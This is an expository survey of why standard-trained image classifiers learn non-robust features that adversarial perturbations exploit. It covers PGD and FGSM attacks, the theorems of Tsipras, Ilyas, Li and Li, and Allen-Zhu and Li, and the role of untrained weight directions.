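# Non-robust features in standard training: why ordinary classifiers learn signals that adversaries can exploit

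## Adversarial examples, standard training and the meaning of a non-robust feature

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though its true class has not changed. The best-known examples are photographs. An attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the picture correctly then labels it as something else, often with high confidence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines an ordinary image network whose accuracy on test images fell from 94.78% to 0% under attack. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since at least 2013, and the paper reports that there is still no consensus on why they exist.

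### Classifiers, attacks and how to measure them

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how poorly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. The loss is small when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Standard training chooses θ to minimise the average loss on unmodified training examples.

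Defining an attack requires a perturbation set Δ(x), the set of changes an attacker may make to x. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common rule for small images lets the attacker change every value by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The rule bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value. Some experiments instead bound the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of the whole change. Both bounds roughly approximate the changes a person would not notice.

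The usual way to search this set is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every value a small distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it. After some tens of repetitions, the loss stops rising. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist, but it would be hard to find by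 following gradients.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. The measured figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may be found later. Transfer is the success of a perturbation made for one model against another. It matters here because it is hard to explain by the accidents of one network's training alone.

### Rare pockets or many small changes

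Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They found a hard-to-see change that worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled a whole set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after they were altered this way.

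The size of the adversarial changes alone could not explain the errors they caused. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the images correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

A network can classify new images accurately yet fail on inputs very close to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that this happens because adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered through the input space much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. A random draw would almost never land in a pocket, so test accuracy would stay high, but there would be a pocket close to any given image. Their own transfer results fit this explanation awkwardly. They split the MNIST training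 images into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations made for the first network produced a 5.9% error rate in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. It is hard to see why networks trained on different images would have pockets in the same places.

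Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made that objection and proposed something simpler. Networks, in their account, are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Take a model that multiplies each of the n = 3,072 values of a small colour image by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose the weights have an average size of m = 0.05. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by

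$$\varepsilon m n = 0.031 \times 0.05 \times 3{,}072 \approx 4.8.$$

That is enough to take a logistic classifier from 92% confidence in one class to 92% confidence in the other, although no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of around 0.09 if the weights are similar in size. The adversarial shift grows with the number of pixel values, even when the limit on each one stays the same.

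The argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little compute because it takes a single PGD-like step of size ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where the images are nearly black and white, it raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues followed a network's output along the attack direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers rather than scattered pockets. They suggested that attacks transfer between models because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. On inputs that fooled both a deep network and a linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

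Later work has challenged the strict version of the linear account. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, so the account suggests that an image and its adversarial counterpart should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. The number of boundaries does not measure how sharply the network bends at each one, so the network could still be approximately linear on a coarser scale. The strict version also fails to explain why PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, beats the one-step attack, since it would have no such advantage on an exactly linear model.

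The argument that many small changes add up still holds wherever a network is roughly linear. But it takes the weights as given, so it explains how an attacker can exploit a model that responds to faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, not why training produces such a model.

### What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) answered that such patterns help to predict the label. Their definitions use two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution D. In a deep network, the features are the values in the layer just before the output.

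A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on ordinary data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains after the attacker has done the worst the perturbation set allows to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

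Here "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can push the feature's average agreement with the label below zero, so that it points to the wrong class.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier must tell photographs of ships (+1) from photographs of aeroplanes (−1). We lay a chessboard pattern over the pixels and subtract the average brightness of the black squares from that of the white squares. Suppose that, because of texture or the camera, this difference averages +0.01 for ships and −0.01 for aeroplanes, with an overall standard deviation of 0.02. Dividing it by 0.02 gives a feature with ρ = 0.5. If the values follow a bell curve within each class, the feature's sign alone identifies the class about 72% of the time, even though people looking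 at the photographs would not notice it.

An attacker with ε = 8/255 can raise one set of squares and lower the other. This moves the difference by 2 × 0.031, which is 3.1 units of the rescaled feature. The average agreement with the label falls from 0.5 to about −2.6, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

Another feature is the brightness of the top half of the picture minus that of the bottom half. Suppose it averages +0.1 for ships, with pale sky over dark water, and −0.1 for aeroplanes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This feature also has ρ = 0.5, so it predicts the label as well as the chessboard feature does. The same attacker can move it by only 0.31 units, which leaves an agreement of about 0.19, so it is robustly useful. The chessboard feature is fragile because its natural variation is small compared with the change the attacker can make. Robustness also depends on the perturbation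 set. With a limit of 1/255, the chessboard feature would keep an agreement of about 0.11 and count as robust.

These definitions do not mention people. Non-robust features are often described as patterns that humans cannot interpret. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) describes them this way, but presents this as a side-effect of their fragility. Experiments are needed to test whether humans really cannot interpret them.

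A feature's usefulness is also an average, so a feature with ρ = 0.5 will mislead a classifier on many individual images even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified photographs. Only the standard network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 2,140 correctly. With fine detail filtered out of those 2,140, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. These images were chosen because the standard network had failed on them, so its score could only rise, and some of the improvement may be chance. Still, the result is what one would expect if fragile signals help on average but hurt in a minority of cases.

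### What each kind of training rewards

The two training objectives differ by one operation:

| Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|
| $\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$ | $\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$ |

In practice, the average is over the training examples. Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it finds a perturbation that raises the loss on each example in the current batch, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples.

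The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues consider adds up its features with weights w_f and takes the sign of the total. Their simplest loss is minus the average of y times that total. Giving a feature the weight w > 0 lowers this standard loss by w times the feature's usefulness, so standard training uses any predictive feature, however fragile. The chessboard and top-minus-bottom features each lower the loss by 0.5w, so standard training does not favor either. Under the adversarial objective, with each feature taken alone, the top-minus-bottom feature still lowers the loss, by 0.19w, while the chessboard feature raises it by 2.6w.

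### Two explanations

The first explanation of adversarial examples is that networks learn fragile signals because those signals predict the label, and an attacker reverses them. The signals are in the data, so separate networks should learn similar ones, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The perturbations themselves should also carry information about the class, which Ilyas and colleagues tested by training new networks on perturbed images.

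A second explanation is that training leaves some weights unadjusted, which an attacker can exploit even if the data contain no fragile signal. In MNIST, the pixels at the edge of the image are almost always black. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the loss, so the weight can keep its random initial value. An attacker who brightens that pixel can then change the network's output. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) gives a mathematical version, in which the trained network can have a large gradient in directions where the data do not vary.

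Only the first explanation concerns non-robust features in the strict sense, where the fragile part of the feature must itself predict the label. The formal definition is looser. For example, adding a large multiple of the brightness at the image's edge to a robustly useful feature doesn't change its value on ordinary images, where that brightness is zero. The new feature is just as useful as the original, but an attacker can disrupt it by changing the edge pixels. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind and argue that their experiments close it, because networks could not learn the task from fragile parts that carry no information.

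In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit a quirk of one trained model rather than a predictive signal in the data. They found signs that both kinds of example exist. They applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in the network's training to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples built not to transfer to other networks returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds.

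Both explanations can be true of the same network, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for causes other than the one they propose. However, the remedies differ in their effect on accuracy. A network that gives up a signal that predicts the label will lose some accuracy on ordinary images, unless other signals make up for it. Eliminating a response that no training example tests could in principle avoid that loss.

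## Proofs that training for average accuracy relies on weak, fragile signals

Researchers cannot easily test on photographs whether other signals can replace the fragile ones, because nobody has a full list of the signals in photographs. Theorists therefore study artificial data in which they choose every signal. In some of these data sets, no classifier can reach the highest accuracy without the fragile signals. In others, a robust classifier would be just as accurate, but standard training still produces a fragile one.

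### One strong signal and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak coordinates follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose p = 0.9, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02.

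A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 90% of the time, while one that uses a single weak coordinate is right about 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak coordinates still has mean 0.02y, and its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε = 0.04. Moving each weak coordinate by 0.04 against the label shifts the mean of their average from 0.02y to −0.02y, and accuracy falls to about 2.3%. This change is small compared with each weak coordinate's spread of 1. The strong coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.96 in magnitude at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ remains 90% accurate. The most accurate classifier possible combines x₁ with the weak coordinates and reaches 98.8%, but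 the same attack reduces its accuracy to 6.7%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's limit ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.9, the bound is 9δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 9% robust accuracy, and one with 95% standard accuracy can have at most 45%.

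The proof relies on the attack giving the weak coordinates the distribution they would have under the opposite label. On ordinary inputs, x₁ agrees with the weak coordinates 90% of the time and conflicts with them 10% of the time. Let a be the classifier's error rate when they agree and b its error rate when they conflict. Its overall error is then 0.9a + 0.1b. The attack swaps the two frequencies, so 90% of inputs now contain a conflict. In an ordinary conflict the weak coordinates point to the true label, and in an attacked one x₁ does, but the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. The classifier is therefore right on attacked conflicts as often as it is wrong on ordinary ones, at rate b. By the same reasoning, it is right on the remaining 10% of inputs at rate a. Its accuracy under attack is 0.1a + 0.9b, which is at most nine times its ordinary error.

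This argument holds for any type of classifier and any amount of training data. The bound is also tight, because at 90% standard accuracy it allows 90% robust accuracy, which the classifier that uses only x₁ attains.

The theorem concerns what is possible. Tsipras and colleagues also showed what training produces for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises any example it does not classify correctly by a clear margin. If η is at least 4/√d (0.04 in the example) and p is at most 0.975, minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss puts no weight on the weak coordinates, and both accuracies equal p. As with the chessboard feature, any weight on a weak coordinate does more harm than good once the attacker can shift that coordinate by more than its mean, η.

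In this model, attacks transfer between classifiers as a direct result of the data. The attack uses only the label, not the classifier's weights, so it works on every classifier that relies on the weak coordinates.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST. With ε = 0.2, an attack reduced the standard classifier's accuracy on the training images from 98.4% to 13.7%, and an adversarially trained classifier's from 94.1% to 76.1%. The sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an attacker can move the score, was 41 for the standard classifier and 14 for the adversarially trained one. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially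 trained one. The account therefore works well for a linear classifier on simple images, where each pixel is its own feature, so the fragile ones are easy to find and delete.

### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

A signal can be fragile without having thousands of parts. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data in which each class y = ±1 forms a Gaussian cloud with mean yμ and covariance Σ, the matrix that describes the cloud's spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, this rule weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

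In an example with two coordinates, the means are 1 and 0.2 and the variances are 1 and 0.01, so the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. An input at the centre of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, and the classifier is right about 98.7% of the time. The second coordinate's large weight is justified because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, which gives 97.7% accuracy on its own. The first coordinate alone gives 84.1%.

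An attacker limited by the ℓ2 length of the change does the most damage by moving the input directly against the weight vector (1, 20), which has length 20.02. Each unit of movement lowers the score by 20.02, so a shift of length 5/20.02, or about 0.25, brings a typical score to zero. Almost all of that shift is in the second coordinate. If the classifier used only the first coordinate, the attacker would need a shift of length 1.

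A move of 0.25 is 2.5 standard deviations of the data along the second coordinate and 0.25 standard deviations along the first. Both moves are the same size in the attacker's ℓ2 norm. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this mismatch between the ℓ2 norm and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in units of the data's standard deviations.

Their first theorem puts a number on it. They replace the hard limit with a price C for larger changes, and find that the attacker raises the loss by

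$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\Sigma - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d,$$

where I is the identity matrix and d is the number of coordinates. With C = 200, the narrow coordinate of the example contributes 3.00 to this sum and the wide one 0.01. If both had the same variance, with the total unchanged, the whole sum would be 0.04. For a given total variance, a perfectly round cloud gives the smallest value.

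The theorem's loss measures how improbable an input is under the fitted cloud, not how often the classifier errs. The mean μ does not appear in the formula, so a low-variance coordinate raises this loss even if its mean is the same for both classes. The classifier would give such a coordinate no weight. Low variance makes a coordinate sensitive, but an attacker can use it to change the label only if it also separates the classes.

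Robust training in this model leaves the learned mean alone and changes the learned covariance to

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

As the attacker's limit grows, the learned covariance moves closer to the identity. This blending acts as if the narrow coordinate were noisier than it is, and so reduces its weight. Setting 1/λ = 0.1 in the example gives:

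| | Standard training | Robust training, 1/λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variances | 1 and 0.01 | 1.19 and 0.137 |
| Weights | 1 and 20 | 0.84 and 1.46 |
| Standard accuracy | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| Shift that brings a typical score to zero | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy under the worst shift of length 0.25 | 50% | 80% |

The formula holds for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, with attack limits below some threshold. The relaxation becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows, so with only two coordinates the figures show the direction of the effect but not the precise optimum. The weights also turn towards the line joining the two class means, and the angle between them falls from about 76 to 49 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people.

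*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy on a related mixture of Gaussians, leaving it strictly below the best attainable in all but one special case. This happens because the weights no longer point along Σ⁻¹μ.

### What gradient descent learns when it has a choice

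In the proofs so far, the most accurate classifier uses the fragile signal, so any method that maximises accuracy will use it too. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead built data on which a robust network and a fragile one can both be almost perfectly accurate, and asked which of the two gradient descent finds.

Each image in the data model consists of patches, and each class has a robust pattern u and a non-robust pattern v. A patch contains either αu or βv, plus random noise. The robust patches are few but strong, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust patches are many but faint, like fur texture blended into a background, with β about the size of the noise. Formally, α is much larger than β, but the sum of α^τ over the robust patches is much smaller than the sum of β^τ over the non-robust ones, for some τ ≥ 3. The attacker's limit is about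 the size of β, which is large enough to replace v in a patch with another class's pattern but too small to weaken u much.

The network has one layer of filters. Its score for class i is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \widetilde{\mathrm{ReLU}}\left(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle\right),$$

where w_{i,r} is a filter and x_p is a patch. The smoothed ReLU is zero for negative inputs, grows like the cube of small positive ones and becomes linear for larger ones. If every filter points along its class's u, the loss can come very close to zero and almost no attack succeeds. If every filter points along v, the loss can come just as close to zero and almost every attack succeeds. The standard loss does not separate the two solutions.

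Li and Li proved that gradient descent from small random weights ends at the fragile solution. If the patches have sufficiently high dimension, then with high probability the trained network correctly classifies all the training images and nearly all new ones. It still recognises the classes in images with every robust pattern removed. When an attacker replaces βv with the pattern of another class chosen at random, the network misclassifies nearly every image.

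The reason lies in the first stage of training. Let A be a filter's weight on u and B its weight on v. While both are small, each step of gradient descent changes them roughly as follows:

$$A \leftarrow A + cA^2\sum_{\text{robust}}\alpha^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + cB^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}}\beta^3,$$

with the same small constant c. Li and Li ran a simulation with one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, which makes the two sums 8 and 15. Growth depends on the square of the current weight, so an early lead widens quickly. If both weights start at the same value and follow these equations, B becomes very large by the time A has little more than doubled. The network then classifies the training images correctly, hardly any loss remains to drive further learning, and A stays small.

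Adversarial training begins the same way. Li and Li use an attack with a single gradient step, and while the weights are tiny, the gradient is too small for the attack to do much. Once B has grown, the attack erases the non-robust patterns and B stops rising. The simulation's attack limit was 1.2, so a robust patch of strength 2 keeps a strength of at least 0.8. A therefore continues to grow, at no less than about a sixteenth of its original rate. The switch came near epoch 150 of 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and robust accuracy was zero until then. The second main theorem is that adversarial training ends with a network that resists nearly every allowed perturbation, including those the one-step attack would not find.

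These proofs cover a two-layer network and patterns that are all perpendicular to one another. Li and Li list deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as open problems. They also tracked the training of larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and found that non-robust features dominated under standard training. To measure this, they made images that matched the internal representation of either a standard or an adversarially trained network, and counted the first set as non-robust and the second as robust. This shows which kind of network a model comes to resemble during training, but it is weaker evidence that real images are made of sparse strong patches and dense faint ones.

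Gradient descent can make the same kind of mistake on other data. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied classes that each contain several clusters. They proved that gradient descent gives each neuron an average of the cluster centres, even though it could have learned each cluster separately. An attacker can then push an input against that average. They also report that more detailed supervision can make the network more robust, which suggests that ordinary class labels leave out information that a robust solution would use.

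### Good features with a small contamination

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) instead models standard training as finding the robust features and then slightly corrupting them.

They write each input as x = Mz + ξ. The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are perpendicular patterns, z lists how much of each pattern the input contains, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z differ from zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w* that are all of similar size. After standard training, a typical successful neuron in their two-layer ReLU network has weights of the form

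$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\,M_j + \sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)w^*_{j'}M_{j'},$$

where Θ means "of the order of". The neuron has learned one pattern well, and has added a trace of every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call these traces a dense mixture.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, let d = 10,000 and k = 28. An ordinary input of length 1 contains only about 28 of the patterns, so it excites the mixture by at most about k/d, or 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 that contains a little of every pattern excites it by about k/√d, or 0.28, which is a hundred times as much. The traces therefore have almost no effect on ordinary inputs but leave the network vulnerable to an attacker who perturbs an input along all the patterns at once.

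The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves a neuron towards whatever agrees with the label on average, whether or not the extra agreement is necessary. The weighted sum of all the patterns always agrees in this way. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the mixture appears even if training starts from pure patterns. They proved that the network reaches nearly perfect standard accuracy with nearly zero robust accuracy, and that unlimited data, a penalty on large weights and extremely long training do not prevent this. Adversarial training from that point brings robust accuracy close to 100% while changing only a vanishing share of the weights.

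In Li and Li's patch model, adversarial training must build up a robust feature that standard training neglected, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's model the robust feature is already there and adversarial training cleans it.

The dense mixture also fits neither of the two explanations of adversarial examples well. Gradient descent picks it up because it correlates with the label. This makes it different from a direction that is absent from the data, where other proofs show that a network can keep a large response it never learned. But the mixture contributes almost nothing to accuracy, and if the noise is strong, a linear classifier that used only that direction would do poorly.

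Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of purification in real networks. In a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, most neurons changed little in direction when adversarial training followed standard training. The accuracy figures fit the theory less well. In the theorem, purification barely reduces standard accuracy. But when they continued training a standard CIFAR-10 network adversarially at ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy rose from zero to 46.0% and its standard accuracy fell from 93.9% to 73.7%. Purification may well be part of what happened, but it does not explain the 20-point drop in standard accuracy.

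### Useful signals and necessary signals

In all these models, the researchers designed the data to contain the fragile signals or the structure that produces them. The theorems prove that such data produce fragile classifiers, but they don't show that photographs have the same properties. Modest changes to the assumptions can also reverse the results.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues assumes that the noise in each weak coordinate is independent. If the noise in every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.01, the average of all 10,000 would be right about 58% of the time instead of 97.7%. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. A classifier can cancel some of that shared variation by comparing pixels, as the chessboard feature does, but the benefit of pooling weak signals is still much less certain than in the model. Li and Li's result similarly depends on the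 balance between the robust and non-robust features. If the single robust patch in their simulation had strength 3 instead of 2, its sum would be 27, against 15 for the non-robust feature, and the same growth equations would favour the robust feature.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is just as sensitive to assumptions about the data. If x₁ were always right (p = 1), a classifier using only x₁ would be perfectly accurate and robust, and the bound of Tsipras and colleagues would place no limit on robust accuracy. If the two Gaussian clouds were round, the distance measure implied by the data would match the attacker's. Allen-Zhu and Li note that standard training already gives the best robust accuracy on well-conditioned Gaussian data, where the clouds have a similar spread in every direction.

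A signal can therefore be useful without being necessary. In the case p = 1 again, with 10,000 weak coordinates of mean 0.02 and weights that start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on a logistic loss gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its average agreement with the label, which is 1 for x₁ and 0.02 for each weak coordinate. The weak coordinates together then contribute 4 to the average score, and x₁ contributes 1. This classifier is right 99.4% of the time, but a shift of 0.04 reduces its accuracy to about 6%, although x₁ alone would never have been wrong. Longer training would gradually increase the relative weight on x₁, so how fragile the final classifier is depends on when training stops.

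Ilyas and colleagues describe another such case, in which many perfectly accurate classifiers exist but training with standard losses produces one that is not robust. Only robust training finds a boundary that is both perfectly accurate and robust. The models of Li and Li and of Allen-Zhu and Li are also examples. In all of these cases, standard training learns the fragile signal because doing so reduces the loss at that point in training, even though a network could be equally accurate without it.

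Robustness also depends on the form of the classifier. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposed that adversarial training loses accuracy because the available classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate. On Allen-Zhu and Li's data, for example, a linear classifier must add up every pattern, including faint ones, and a perturbation of length around 1/√d (0.01 in the example above) can defeat it. A network that ignores any pattern below a threshold can withstand perturbations approaching 1/√k, or about 0.19. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that low-degree polynomials do little better than guessing under a suitable attack on such data.

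*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* also describes a result for classifiers of unrestricted form. As the attacker's limit shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to the classifier with the shortest boundary between the classes among those with the highest accuracy. Adversarial training then chooses among equally accurate classifiers, so no accuracy is lost. This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies only when the limit is at least 2η. Above that limit, in their data, making the classifier more complex does not help.

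Where accuracy and robustness conflict, the size of the trade-off depends on how much the fragile signals contribute to accuracy. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds in a linear analysis that the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, giving up those coordinates lowers accuracy from 98.8% to 90%.

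In real networks, how much adversarial training reduces accuracy varies with the task and the attack. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that standard accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6% with adversarial training at ε = 2/255, and to 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy, which was 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for standard training. With few training images, it even raised accuracy on MNIST, presumably because the perturbed copies served as extra data. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap with ordinary models, but that the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

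A gap of this kind does not prove that the lost signals were necessary, because it could also arise if the network is too small to represent a robust solution or if robust learning needs more examples. People are often cited as proof that accuracy and robustness can go together. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, some of the accuracy of today's best networks may still come from brittle features and would be lost under adversarial training.

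## Directions that the training data leave undetermined

In the theoretical models described so far, the attacker exploits a signal that occurs in the training data and correlates with the label. A network can also respond strongly to changes that never occur in its training data, because these responses do not affect the training loss.

### A linear model with 990 untrained directions

Suppose that each input has 1,000 coordinates but that all the data, for training and testing alike, lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. This would happen if every image were a mixture of the same ten pictures. A linear model gives each input the score s = w·x, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example is

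$$\nabla_w L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,x,$$

which is the input multiplied by a number. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, and any combination of vectors in the subspace also lies in the subspace. Training changes the part of w inside the subspace and leaves the perpendicular part, w⊥, exactly where it started. On ordinary inputs w⊥·x = 0, so the untrained part affects neither training accuracy nor test accuracy.

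If the initial weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, their untrained part w⊥ has a length of about 0.1 × √990 = 3.15. An attacker who moves an input a distance t against w⊥ lowers its score by 3.15t, so a move of about 1.6 cancels a score of 5. If the input's coordinates are typically about 1 in size, its length is about 31.6, and the move is only 5% of that. The trained part of the weights can be far shorter than w⊥, because a length of 0.16 is enough to produce a score of 5 on an input this long.

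Random noise of length 1.6 would shift the score by only about 0.16 through w⊥, since a random direction in 1,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. The model therefore explains why networks tolerate noise much better than adversarial changes. It does not explain why adversarial changes transfer between networks, because two models with separate random starts have unrelated untrained parts, and a perturbation made for one would shift the other's score by only about 0.16.

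Two simple remedies are to start with smaller weights and to use weight decay, which multiplies all the weights by a number slightly less than 1 at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, weight decay multiplies the untrained part of the weights by (1 − ηλ)^T over T steps, while minimizing the loss keeps restoring the weights needed to fit the data.

| Initial standard deviation | Weight decay | Final length of w⊥ | Move along w⊥ that cancels a score of 5 |
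|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 3.15 | 1.6 |
| 0.032 (1/√1,000, a standard choice) | none | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.31 | 16 |
| 0.1 | ηλ = 0.00005 for 50,000 steps | 0.26 | 19 |

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate of the update separately, which can move the update out of the subspace.

Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so directions are undetermined to different degrees. Where the variance is tiny, training may barely change the weight. In a linear model with squared error, the weight along a direction of variance v keeps a share (1 − ηv)^T of its initial error after T steps at learning rate η. With η = 0.1 and 50,000 steps, that share is practically zero for v = 0.01 and 99.5% for v = 0.000001.

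### The same argument for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi extended the argument to two-layer ReLU networks in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network computes a weighted sum of m neurons, with the weights fixed at ±1/√m. Neuron i outputs w_i·x if that is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient for each w_i is again a linear combination of training inputs, so the part of w_i perpendicular to the data doesn't change during training.

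If the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions empty and an input activates k neurons, the gradient of the output perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With 990 of 1,000 dimensions empty and half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.5. The network's gradient then stays large in the empty directions however well the network fits the data.

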